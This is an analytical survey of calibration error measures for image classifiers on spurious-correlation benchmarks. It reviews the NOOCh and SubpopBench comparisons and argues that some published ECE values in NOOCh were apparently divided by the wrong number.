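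Evaluations of weather and economic forecasts have the same problem. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulated 10,000 observations and compared an ideal forecaster with one who added 2.5 to every ideal forecast. Over all observations, the ideal forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the exaggerating forecaster's was 2.51. On the largest 5% of observations alone, the exaggerating forecaster did better, with 1.16 against 1.35. Grouping cases by forecast instead of by outcome avoids the problem. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the same advice, and argues that sorting cases by outcome is enough to bias an evaluation. ECE groups predictions by confidence, but this does not remove the bias if someone has already sorted the images by label.

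When a model gets every image in a misleading set wrong, its ECE equals its average confidence in those wrong answers. This is useful to measure because lower confidence is better for anyone who acts on the answers. But a high ECE on such a set does not show that the model was miscalibrated on the mix of images it was trained for. A test set with a new mix, such as the Waterbirds test set, is fairer because a model can in principle be calibrated on it.

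### Errors that cancel

Suppose a model reports a confidence of 0.8 for every image in two groups of equal size, and is right on 95% of one group and 65% of the other. Its pooled accuracy is 0.80, which matches its confidence, so the pooled ECE is 0. Each group on its own has an ECE of 0.15, from underconfidence in the first and overconfidence in the second. Finer bins would not reveal this, because all the predictions have the same confidence. The model is calibrated on the pooled data by the usual definition, but it is overconfident for someone whose images all come from the second group.

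Binning also lets errors cancel between predictions of different confidence that fall in the same bin. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove that for any choice of bins, the binned error can be 0 while the true error is at least 0.49. They also found a smaller gap in practice, when they recalibrated a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Its measured calibration error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as high.

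Errors can also cancel between labels. In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) computed ECE separately for each label and averaged the results. They used this measure to evaluate histogram binning, a post-hoc method that replaces each confidence with the accuracy of similar predictions on held-out data. On ImageNet, histogram binning cut ordinary ECE by 78%, from 0.067 to 0.015, but cut the per-label average by only 19%, from 0.224 to 0.181.

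Calibration errors on a small group can have little effect on overall ECE, even if other errors don't cancel them out. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set. If a model's confidence were 0.6 too high on all of them, they would add at most 0.007 to the overall ECE. Reporting ECE per group reveals such errors, but if the groups are defined partly by label, the problem of selecting examples by label returns. Grouping by background alone avoids this problem.

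### Noise in small groups

Take a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences are all close to 0.8, and test it on 100 images in ten equally filled bins. Each bin holds ten images, and the model will get eight of them right on average, but often seven or nine. ECE counts every such deviation as an error, whichever way it goes. With $n$ images, $B$ bins and accuracy $p$, the ECE to expect from noise alone is roughly

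$$0.8 \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)\,B}{n}}$$

| Test images | Images per bin | Expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 |

The noise also makes differences between models look smaller. Suppose a second model assigns a confidence of 0.8 to the same 100 images but has a true accuracy of 0.65. Its expected ECE is about 0.17, which is only about 0.07 higher than the first model's, although their true calibration errors differ by 0.15.

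Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias in simulations based on the outputs of real image classifiers. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models. They also found that with fewer than 500 examples, a test can reliably detect miscalibration only if it exceeds 10%, and that detecting a miscalibration of 2% takes more than 10,000 examples. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*, needed about 10 million examples to guarantee a bound on the calibration error of a two-label classifier to within 0.01 or 0.02. Ordinary ECE did very well in three of their four synthetic tests, but in the fourth its error stayed large no matter how much data they added.

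Misleading groups are usually the small ones, so noise alone can make a model look worse calibrated on them. Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem with a skin lesion classifier in *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis*. Their data had about 20 times as many images of light skin as of dark skin, and the classifier seemed better calibrated on light skin by several measures, including ECE. The differences disappeared when they cut the larger group down to the size of the smaller one. Smaller samples also make real differences harder to detect, so they repeated the test on artificial data with known probabilities. ECE again rose as the sample shrank.

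### Rare labels

In many image collections, any given object is absent from most images. Suppose 50 of 1,000 images show a cow. A model that answers "no cow" with 95% confidence for every image misses every cow, yet it has an accuracy of 95% and an ECE of 0. If it gave the same answers with 99% confidence, its ECE would still be only 0.04.

Another model finds 40 of the 50 cows, raises 10 false alarms, and gives every answer at 95% confidence. It is right on 980 of the 1,000 images, so its ECE is 0.03, which is worse than that of the model that always gives the same answer at 95% confidence. But its NLL is much better, at 0.11 against 0.20.

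The effect also distorts comparisons between training methods. For a model that cannot tell the images apart, full label weights raise ECE on the original mix from 0 to 0.45. When the object's label is rare, a method that makes a model more likely to report the object can therefore look badly calibrated compared with ERM, even if it finds more of the objects.

Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, show that uninformative confidences can achieve a low ECE even without rare labels. They took an ImageNet classifier with 85% accuracy and replaced all its confidences with its average accuracy on held-out images. The predicted labels stayed the same, but the confidences no longer helped distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones. ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002, far below the 0.026 that temperature scaling achieved,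 while NLL more than doubled, from 0.65 to 1.45. They point out that many influential papers report mainly ECE and accuracy, which would not expose this problem, and recommend always adding NLL or a similar score.

### Other measures

None of the alternatives below undoes selection by label, because that problem lies in the choice of test images and not in the formula.

| Measure | What it fixes | What remains |
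|---|---|---|
| Equal-mass bins | Nearly empty bins; part of the small-sample bias | Cancellation between groups; rare labels |
| Debiased estimate | Most of the small-sample bias | Cancellation; rare labels |
| Smooth calibration error | Jumps caused by tiny changes in confidence or in the bins | Cancellation between groups; rare labels |
| ECE per group | Cancellation between groups; small groups lost in the average | More noise, because each group is smaller |
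| Signed gap | Shows over- or underconfidence; no upward bias | Errors at different confidences cancel |
| Brier score, NLL | No bins; expose constant answers | Mix calibration with accuracy |

Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of predictions. Neural networks are often so confident that nearly all their predictions fall into the top one or two equal-width bins. Roelofs and colleagues found less bias with equal-mass bins on all three image datasets they simulated. They also proposed using the largest number of bins for which accuracy never falls as confidence rises. For ten networks, they used both their version of ECE and the standard one to choose among three recalibration methods. The choice matched their best estimate of the right one for seven networks with their version and for three with standard ECE.

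The debiased estimate subtracts the error that noise alone would produce. It works with squared gaps. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $n$ images, with accuracy $a_b$ and average confidence $c_b$, the estimate is

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n} \left[ (c_b - a_b)^2 - \frac{a_b (1 - a_b)}{n_b - 1} \right]$$

For the calibrated model with ten images per bin, the squared gap and the correction both average 0.016, so the corrected estimate averages zero, though individual estimates can be negative. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of test images needed grows with the square root of the number of bins for the corrected estimate, but with the number of bins for the uncorrected one.

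Smooth calibration error addresses another defect of ECE, which can change sharply when a model's predictions barely change. In *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022) give an example with two equally common images, one with label 0 and one with label 1. A model that gives both a 0.5 probability of label 1 has an ECE of 0. If it gives them 0.49 and 0.51 respectively, its ECE rises to 0.49. Sorting the probabilities into equal-width bins does not fix this, because the result is 0 for an odd number of bins and close to 0.5 for an even number. They propose measuring how far a model's predictions are, on average, from those of the nearest perfectly calibrated model, which is 0.01 here.

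That distance is hard to compute, but smooth calibration error approximates it. It multiplies each difference between label and prediction by a weight that can change only gradually with the prediction, and takes the largest average that any such weighting can produce. In the example, the smooth calibration error is about 0.005. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) offers a related measure that avoids choosing bins by smoothing the observations before computing ECE.

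*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer approach, which fits a correction to a model's confidences on part of the test set and then checks on the rest whether the correction moves them in the right direction. A correction that has only fitted noise gains nothing there on average. The paper compares 17 estimators for two-class problems on data with a known calibration error. Most of those that fit and evaluate on the same examples overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for the paper's own method. Equal-mass ECE was still about as accurate as the default version of that method. The classifiers used tabular data, not images, and the test sets had at least 915 examples, so the results may not carry over to very small groups of images.

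Berta and colleagues also split the calibration error into overconfidence and underconfidence. The signed gap, average confidence minus accuracy, shows the direction of the error more crudely. In the two-group example, it is −0.15 for one group and +0.15 for the other. The signed gap is often more reliable than ECE for a small group. For the calibrated model on 100 images, it averages zero and is typically off by 0.03, whereas ECE comes out near 0.10.

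The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. It equals the squared calibration error plus a term that shrinks as the predictions separate the labels better. NLL splits in a similar way. A method that raises accuracy on misleading images can therefore improve both scores without improving calibration. To isolate the calibration part, Ricci Lara and colleagues recalibrated each model on held-out data and measured how much its score improved. On their artificial data, sample size had little effect on this improvement.

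## Natural photographs with objects out of context: the NOOCh comparison

Waterbirds is artificial, and its environments match the misleading cue exactly. Madras and Zemel built NOOCh (Naturally-Occurring Out-of-context Challenge sets) to test the same training methods on ordinary photographs, where context misleads in less orderly ways. They compared ERM with eight other methods, measuring both accuracy and calibration. They report that ERM gives some of the best-calibrated models, even on images with misleading context. But their ECE values for those images look too small, probably because they were divided by the wrong number, and correcting them changes part of the conclusion.

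### How the benchmark finds misleading photographs

The photographs come from COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes in which annotators outlined objects, such as cars and cows, and background materials, such as road and grass. Each of its 171 categories gives a yes-or-no task, such as whether the picture contains a cow. Madras and Zemel split the images into 86,302 for training, 12,328 for validation and 24,657 for testing.

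To find the context of an object $Y$, they compare the area it covers with the area of every other category $C$:

$$A(C, Y) = \mathbb{E}\,[\text{Area}(C) - \text{Area}(Y) \mid Y \text{ is present}]$$

The area is zero if the category is absent. A high value means $C$ usually appears with $Y$ and takes up more of the picture, which should make it easier to detect. Madras and Zemel treat $C$ as a context cue if the value is above 0.05. By this rule, roads are a cue for cars, dining tables for bowls, and grass for cows.

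A hard positive is an image that contains the object even though each of the object's cues covers less than 10% of the picture. A hard negative lacks the object even though at least one cue covers more than 10%. All other images are easy. Madras and Zemel call this the co-occurrence/extractibility (CE) criterion. Their main text gives the threshold as 1, but the figure captions and appendix give 0.1, and only 0.1 makes sense as a share of the picture.

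Their other criterion, Gist, uses the five captions that come with each image. A language model turns the captions into vectors, and the average vector represents the scene. An image is a hard positive if it contains the object but its vector is unlike the average for training images with that object, and a hard negative if it lacks the object but its vector is similar to that average. They set the similarity thresholds so that each task has the same number of hard positives and hard negatives as under CE.

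The two criteria often pick different images. A photograph of cows on pavement is a hard positive under CE, because there is no grass, but not under Gist, because the cows are the subject of the picture. A photograph of a giraffe on a grassy field with a few cows behind it is a hard positive only under Gist, since the field has grass and the cows are not the subject.

Madras and Zemel trained an ERM model on each of the 171 tasks and kept 12 where its NLL on hard examples most exceeded its NLL on all examples. They skipped tasks with fewer than 50 hard images of either kind and a few near-duplicates, such as sheep, which resembled cow. This puts ERM at some disadvantage, since these are tasks where context hurt its predictions most.

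| Task | Hard positives (CE) | Hard negatives (CE) | All positives | Hard images as share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1,539 | 949 | 2,585 | 10.1% |
| Bowl | 944 | 1,084 | 1,463 | 8.2% |
| Boat | 361 | 756 | 649 | 4.5% |
| Fire hydrant | 189 | 1,577 | 332 | 7.2% |
| Airplane | 258 | 3,622 | 635 | 15.7% |
| Cow | 194 | 2,360 | 445 | 10.4% |
| Backpack | 607 | 6,413 | 1,183 | 28.5% |
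| Cup | 743 | 6,852 | 1,926 | 30.8% |
| Surfboard | 147 | 4,011 | 750 | 16.9% |
| Tie | 136 | 6,347 | 778 | 26.3% |
| Sports ball | 151 | 6,574 | 860 | 27.3% |
| Kite | 55 | 6,725 | 451 | 27.5% |

"Hard" means very different things in different tasks. Of the test images with a prominent car cue, 52% contain a car, compared with 7% of the rest, so a model that relied only on context would be wrong on every hard image in the car task. Kites appear in only 5.6% of the images with a prominent kite cue and 0.3% of the rest, so such a model would never report a kite and would be right on 99% of the hard images.

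### Training and the choice of settings

All the models start from a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. Madras and Zemel trained it further on each task with an ordinary weight penalty, stopping once the validation loss had not improved for three epochs. They trained each model with three random seeds. For the methods that need environments, they made four per task, based on whether the object was present and whether its strongest cue was present.

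Every method except ERM has a setting that controls how strongly it departs from ordinary training. Madras and Zemel tried three or four values of each setting. They computed the validation loss separately for hard positives and hard negatives, and kept the value that minimized the larger of the two losses.

This rule can favour badly calibrated models. On backpacks, the ERM model has an average loss of 2.04 on hard positives and 0.08 on hard negatives in the test set. A model that answers 0.5 for every image has a loss of 0.69 on both, so it would rank higher under the rule. Some of the models that Madras and Zemel kept are close to this. The CVaR model for backpacks has losses of 0.72 and 0.64, and the IRM model for ties has 0.67 on both. The rule also ignores easy images. ERM has no setting for the rule to choose, so the rule cannot push ERM's confidence towards 0.5.

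Madras and Zemel tried values of 5, 30, 60 and 240 for $K$, the strength of the group-size adjustment in Group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues got their best results on Waterbirds with a much smaller value, 2. If hard positives are as common in the kite task's training set as in its test set, there should be about 190 of them in training. For a group of that size, the adjustment is 0.36 at $K = 5$ and 17 at $K = 240$. At $K = 240$, the adjustment outweighs any normal loss, and the algorithm trains on little besides the smallest group.

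### Accuracy and log loss

The table gives averages over the 12 tasks under the CE criterion. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that the model scores a random image with the object higher than a random image without it. It depends only on how the model ranks images, so a model can have a high AUC and poor calibration.

| Method | AUC, hard | Error, hard positives | Error, hard negatives | NLL, hard positives | NLL, hard negatives | NLL, easy |
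|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.865 | 0.495 | 0.032 | 1.614 | 0.095 | 0.036 |
| CVaR | 0.873 | 0.518 | 0.030 | 0.968 | 0.256 | 0.211 |
| Focal loss | 0.857 | 0.200 | 0.285 | 0.409 | 0.536 | 0.239 |
| Reweighting by label | 0.870 | 0.238 | 0.165 | 0.550 | 0.423 | 0.098 |
| Undersampling by label | 0.869 | 0.410 | 0.063 | 1.399 | 0.164 | 0.045 |
| Reweighting by environment | 0.905 | 0.320 | 0.068 | 0.817 | 0.200 | 0.152 |
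| Undersampling by environment | 0.888 | 0.410 | 0.044 | 1.336 | 0.124 | 0.050 |
| Group DRO | 0.911 | 0.201 | 0.136 | 0.419 | 0.335 | 0.275 |
| IRM | 0.899 | 0.243 | 0.154 | 0.488 | 0.366 | 0.225 |

Methods that use environments rank hard images best on NOOCh, as on Waterbirds, but by a much smaller margin. On Waterbirds, Group DRO beat every other method by at least 0.14 in AUC on the two misleading groups. On NOOCh, it is only 0.006 ahead of simple reweighting by environment. Under the Gist criterion, which the environments describe less well, Group DRO and reweighting by environment both reach 0.849, compared with 0.826 for ERM.

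The NLL on hard positives falls from 1.614 with ERM to 0.419 with Group DRO, which means the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct answer rises from 0.20 to 0.66. But the Group DRO models are more likely to predict the object in every kind of image, so their NLL rises on hard negatives and increases more than sevenfold on easy images.

Hard negatives are also far more common than hard positives in most tasks. When each task's NLL is averaged over all its hard images, the mean over the 12 tasks is 0.27 for ERM and 0.33 for Group DRO. Reweighting by environment (0.25) and undersampling by environment (0.24) are slightly better than ERM, and IRM is the worst of these at 0.37. The large improvement on hard positives is therefore weak evidence of improvement on hard images as a whole.

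Single photographs show the same pattern. Among the hard positives for "car", Group DRO improved most on a photo of a living room with a tiny toy car on a shelf. ERM gave "car" a probability of less than 0.001, and Group DRO gave it 0.87. But on a snowy scene with a stop sign and no car, ERM gave "car" a probability of 0.37 and Group DRO gave it 0.98. Madras and Zemel suspect that emphasizing cars without roads during training made the model more likely to predict a car in this scene.

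The focal loss results are odd. An ideal focal model predicts the same labels as an ERM model, but in the boat task the focal model predicted a boat in 62% of hard negatives, compared with 5% for ERM. It also missed far fewer hard positives. Extra weight on the rare label would have these effects, and in several tasks the focal model's error on hard positives is almost identical to that of reweighting by label. The paper's formula for focal loss has no such weight, but many implementations include one. If the weight was used here, the calibration results for focal loss reflect both the weight and the focal loss itself.

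### The published calibration results

These are the ECE values that Madras and Zemel report, again averaged over the 12 tasks:

| Method | Hard images, CE | Hard images, Gist | Easy images, CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| CVaR | 0.025 | 0.024 | 0.116 |
| Focal loss | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.109 |
| Reweighting by label | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| Undersampling by label | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.003 |
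| Reweighting by environment | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.039 |
| Undersampling by environment | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Group DRO | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.065 |
| IRM | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.055 |

Two things surprised Madras and Zemel. By the other measures, models that did better on hard images tended to do worse on easy ones, but ERM and undersampling had the best calibration on both. They suggest that thinking more about calibration might offer a way around the usual trade-off. They also found that environment-based methods were no better calibrated than the rest, even on hard images. (Undersampling by environment belongs to both categories, and has the lowest value of all on hard images.)

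The ECE values for hard images are suspiciously low. An average ECE of 0.005 would mean that ERM is almost perfectly calibrated on images where it misses half of the objects. Group DRO, CVaR and focal loss also appear to be several times better calibrated on hard images than on easy ones.

### A likely error in the ECE values

Nearly all outputs of the CVaR model for backpacks are close to 0.5, as the theory predicts when the hardest examples stay hard. The model misses 88.3% of the 607 hard positives and wrongly detects a backpack in 2.2% of the 6,413 hard negatives. Overall, it classifies 90% of the hard images correctly.

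The NLL gives its confidence. An NLL of 0.644 on hard negatives corresponds to a probability of $e^{-0.644} = 0.525$ for "no backpack". On hard positives, 0.719 corresponds to 0.487 for "backpack", so 0.513 for "no backpack". The average confidence is about 0.52, and the gap between confidence and accuracy is about 0.38. ECE cannot be smaller than this overall gap, yet the published value is 0.108.

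The hard images make up 28.5% of the test set, and 0.38 times 28.5% is 0.108. The calculation would give this value if it added up the errors of the 7,020 hard images but divided by all 24,657 test images. The same explanation fits the other tasks in which the CVaR model's confidence is low enough to estimate this way, and it fits the easy images too. Each column below is rounded separately.

| Task and images | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap | Share of test set | Gap × share | Published ECE |
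|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack, hard | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.285 | 0.108 | 0.108 |
| Backpack, easy | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.715 | 0.309 | 0.308 |
| Cup, hard | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.308 | 0.113 | 0.113 |
| Cup, easy | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.692 | 0.295 | 0.295 |
| Bowl, hard | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.082 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Bowl, easy | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.918 | 0.397 | 0.395 |
| Tie, hard | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.263 | 0.041 | 0.039 |
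| Tie, easy | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.737 | 0.104 | 0.097 |

The fit is a little looser for ties because the model's outputs vary more there, so converting an average NLL into a probability underestimates the average confidence. Under the Gist criterion, the same calculation gives 0.106 for backpacks and 0.105 for cups, exactly matching the published values.

A different definition of ECE does not explain the low values. *Exepected Calibration Error(ECE) and Maximum Calibration Error (MCE)*, part of the documentation for the calzone software package, distinguishes between ECE based on the probability of one particular class and ECE based on the probability of the predicted class. With the first version, the gap would be about 0.39 for both backpacks and cups, so the published values would still be far too small. Dividing by the size of the whole test set would give 0.111 and 0.121, which still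 fit the published values less well than the second version does.

The problem may also extend beyond CVaR. On the hard car images, the ERM model is right 69% of the time and has an average NLL of 0.79. A perfectly calibrated two-label model with that accuracy would have an NLL of at most 0.62, and one that always gave each label a probability of 0.5 would have an NLL of 0.69. These figures fit an ECE of 0.17 much better than the published 0.017.

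Madras and Zemel do not mention dividing by the whole test set. The error is inferred from their tables, and only the code that produced the values could confirm it.

### The values after rescaling

If the inference is right, multiplying each published value by 24,657 and dividing by the number of hard images in the task recovers the true ECE. The published values are rounded to three decimals, and this scaling magnifies the rounding error. The last column gives the largest error the rounding can cause.

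| Task | Multiplier | ERM | Reweighting by environment | Group DRO | IRM | Rounding error, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 9.9 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.005 |
| Bowl | 12.2 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| Boat | 22.1 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| Fire hydrant | 14.0 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.007 |
| Airplane | 6.4 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| Cow | 9.7 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
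| Backpack | 3.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| Cup | 3.2 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.002 |
| Surfboard | 5.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| Tie | 3.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| Sports ball | 3.7 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.002 |
| Kite | 3.6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

Rescaling cannot change which method is best on any task, because it multiplies every method's result by the same number, but it does change the averages across tasks. With the wrong divisor, each task is weighted by its number of hard images, so kite gets 2.7 times the weight of car, even though kite has only 55 hard positives and car has 1,539. The next table shows the rescaled means, first with every task weighted equally and then, for CE, with every hard image weighted equally.

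| Method | Hard, CE, tasks equal | Hard, Gist, tasks equal | Hard, CE, images equal | Easy, CE, tasks equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.046 | 0.053 | 0.029 | 0.003 |
| CVaR | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.143 | 0.147 |
| Focal loss | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.066 | 0.131 |
| Reweighting by label | 0.053 | 0.082 | 0.049 | 0.016 |
| Undersampling by label | 0.043 | 0.054 | 0.029 | 0.004 |
| Reweighting by environment | 0.033 | 0.047 | 0.038 | 0.047 |
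| Undersampling by environment | 0.037 | 0.047 | 0.021 | 0.005 |
| Group DRO | 0.044 | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0.078 |
| IRM | 0.061 | 0.056 | 0.064 | 0.068 |

Rounding could shift the means for hard images by up to 0.004 when tasks are weighted equally, though typically by about 0.001. If the tasks vary independently, the standard deviation of the CE mean across random seeds is about 0.001 for ERM and for reweighting by environment, 0.004 for Group DRO and 0.006 for IRM. The difference between ERM and Group DRO under CE is therefore too small to be meaningful.

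The finding that ERM and undersampling are best calibrated holds on easy images. On hard images it fails for ERM when tasks are weighted equally, because both simple environment-based methods are better calibrated. ERM is also about 15 times worse calibrated on hard images than on easy ones. Reweighting by environment does show the trade-off that Madras and Zemel thought was missing, since it is better calibrated than ERM on hard images and much worse on easy ones. Undersampling by environment mostly avoids this trade-off, with a calibration error of 0.037 on hard images and 0.005 on easy ones.

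The finding that environment-based methods are no better calibrated on hard images holds for IRM, but not for the group as a whole. Undersampling by environment has a lower mean calibration error than ERM under both criteria, however the tasks are weighted. For reweighting by environment, the result depends on how the tasks are weighted. It has lower error than ERM in seven of the 12 tasks and higher error in four, and most of ERM's total error comes from car and bowl. Without those two tasks, ERM would have the lower mean, 0.022 against 0.031. Group DRO does better than ERM under Gist when tasks are weighted equally, but not when images are.

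If the published values are the contributions of hard and easy images to a single ECE, the ECE on the whole test set lies between their difference and their sum. Averaged over the 12 tasks, it is at most 0.008 for ERM, between 0.058 and 0.072 for Group DRO, and between 0.09 and 0.14 for CVaR. The low ECE for ERM agrees with the theory, since the test set has the same mix of images as the training set. The high ECE for CVaR comes mainly from the bowl, backpack and cup tasks. On airplanes and kites, which the networks recognise well, CVaR is about as well calibrated as ERM.

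Even after rescaling, the values for hard images should be read with some caution, because Madras and Zemel used the labels to pick those images. Some of the hard sets are also small. On the 1,117 hard boat images, noise alone could give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of about 0.03, so the 0.02 for reweighting by environment may not reflect miscalibration.

The errors also differ in direction, which ECE does not show. On the hard car images, ERM's high NLL suggests overconfidence in wrong answers. On the hard sports-ball images, the model trained with reweighting by environment has 88% accuracy and an ECE of 0.15. Overconfidence alone could produce an ECE of at most 0.12, because confidence cannot exceed 1, so this model must be underconfident on at least some of these images. Someone relying on the models' confidence would accept too many wrong answers about cars from the ERM model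 and double-check too many correct answers about sports balls from the reweighted one.

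## Twenty methods on shared datasets: the SubpopBench comparison

NOOCh tested robust training on a single collection of photographs. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran a much wider comparison, SubpopBench, training more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They focused mainly on worst-group accuracy, but their appendix also gives an ECE for almost every method on every dataset. On Waterbirds, the robust methods have a lower ECE than ERM. On CelebA, the other standard dataset in this field, ECE more than doubles with the methods that most improve worst-group accuracy.

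### Datasets, training and selection

Four of the image datasets have a cue that can mislead. Besides Waterbirds, these are:

- **CelebA**, more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the misleading cue is gender. Blond men make up 0.9% of the training images.
- **MetaShift**, photographs of cats and dogs, in which cats are more often indoors and dogs outdoors.
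- **ImageNetBG**, photographs of nine kinds of object. Models train on ordinary photographs, and the test images show the objects on backgrounds from other photographs. There are no background labels, so the "worst group" is simply the worst class.

For all four, Yang and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. For each method, they tried 16 random combinations of learning rate, batch size and method-specific settings, such as a $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 5 for focal loss. They then retrained with the best combination using three random seeds. For image networks, their list of settings includes neither a weight penalty nor the group-size adjustment for Group DRO, both of which Sagawa and colleagues relied on to reach 90.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The missing settings may partly explain why Group DRO reaches only 78.6% in SubpopBench.

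Just Train Twice (JTT) trains an ERM model, finds the training examples that model misclassifies, and trains a second model that gives those examples more weight. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) trains an ERM model and then retrains only its last layer on a balanced part of the validation set.

Yang and colleagues ran the comparison in three settings, which differ in how much group information is available. None of them selects models for calibration. In the first, group labels are available for both training and validation, and the selected model is the one with the best worst-group accuracy on the test set. This shows the best each method could do, but nobody could select a model this way in practice.

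### Results with known groups

Each cell gives worst-group accuracy and then ECE, both in percent.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | ImageNetBG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 / 12.9 | 62.6 / 3.3 | 82.6 / 6.3 | 81.0 / 5.8 |
| Reweighting | 86.9 / 7.0 | 89.7 / 7.9 | 85.6 / 4.2 | 81.0 / 5.8 |
| Resampling | 77.7 / 8.0 | 87.4 / 7.4 | 85.6 / 5.2 | 81.0 / 6.0 |
| Group DRO | 78.6 / 9.1 | 89.0 / 8.0 | 85.6 / 3.2 | 78.2 / 4.3 |
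| CVaR | 75.5 / 8.2 | 64.1 / 2.6 | 84.6 / 4.9 | 80.7 / 4.9 |
| IRM | 74.5 / 9.5 | 63.0 / 3.4 | 83.0 / 5.3 | 81.3 / 5.2 |
| Focal loss | 71.6 / 6.9 | 59.1 / 3.2 | 81.5 / 5.2 | 78.4 / 4.4 |
| JTT | 72.0 / 9.0 | 70.0 / 4.1 | 83.6 / 5.9 | 80.5 / 2.4 |
| DFR | 91.0 / 7.1 | 90.4 / 8.9 | 85.4 / 5.7 | 78.5 / 9.9 |

The ranking changes across datasets. Of these nine methods, focal loss has the lowest ECE on Waterbirds, CVaR on CelebA, Group DRO on MetaShift and JTT on ImageNetBG. DFR is among the best on Waterbirds and the worst on CelebA and ImageNetBG.

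All eight alternatives have lower ECE than ERM on Waterbirds (by 3.4 to 6.0 points) and MetaShift (by 0.4 to 3.1 points). On CelebA, DFR raises ECE by 5.6 points, Group DRO by 4.7, reweighting by 4.6 and resampling by 4.1, while the other four stay within a point of ERM. On ImageNetBG, only DFR clearly raises ECE, by 4.1 points. Reweighting has exactly the same results as ERM there because the nine classes are equally common, so all the weights are equal.

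MetaShift provides little evidence about which method is more robust. For some methods, worst-group accuracy was identical across all three runs, at 81.5%, 83.1% or 84.6% depending on the method. These percentages correspond to 53, 54 and 55 correct out of 65, so the worst group probably has 65 test images. If so, the gap between ERM at 82.6% and Group DRO at 85.6% is about two images.

### Why Waterbirds and CelebA disagree

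On Waterbirds, part of the improvement comes from a weak baseline. The selected ERM model has an average accuracy of 84.1%, the lowest of any method in the benchmark, and its worst-group accuracy varies by 4.7 points between seeds. In another experiment in the paper, ERM with the same kind of pretrained network reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.5%, compared with 69.1% for the selected model. A better ERM model might well have had a lower ECE too.

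The robust models also do not seem to be any less confident. If a network is overconfident at every level of confidence, as large networks often are, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On Waterbirds, this estimate is 97.0% for ERM, 97.9% for Group DRO (average accuracy 88.8%) and 98.8% for reweighting (91.8%). The robust models have lower ECE because they are right more often. This is more consistent with networks that can memorise their training images than with the ideal background-only model, whose confidence falls to 0.5 under group weights. Focal loss is the only method in the table with a lower estimate than ERM, at 96.2%, and the only one whose loss directly discourages high confidence in a network that fits all its training data.

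The CelebA test set has nearly the same mix of people as the training set, whereas the Waterbirds test set breaks the link between bird and background. About 15% of CelebA's training images and 13% of its test images show blond hair. ERM should therefore be fairly well calibrated on CelebA, and extra weight on rare groups should make calibration worse. Even weights that only balanced blond and non-blond images would multiply the odds of "blond" by 5.7, so an image with a 30% chance of showing blond hair would get a probability of 71%.

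The reported accuracy and precision imply that ERM predicts "blond" for about 16% of the test images, reweighting for 20% and Group DRO for 21%. The true share is 13%, so they overpredict "blond" by about 3, 7 and 8 points, close to their ECE values of 3.3, 7.9 and 8.0. Most of the extra calibration error on CelebA therefore probably comes from a general bias towards "blond", the rare label.

This also helps reconcile SubpopBench with NOOCh, where the test photographs have the same mix as the training photographs and ERM was among the best calibrated on the test set as a whole. Whether robust training helps calibration depends heavily on the mix of images in the test set.

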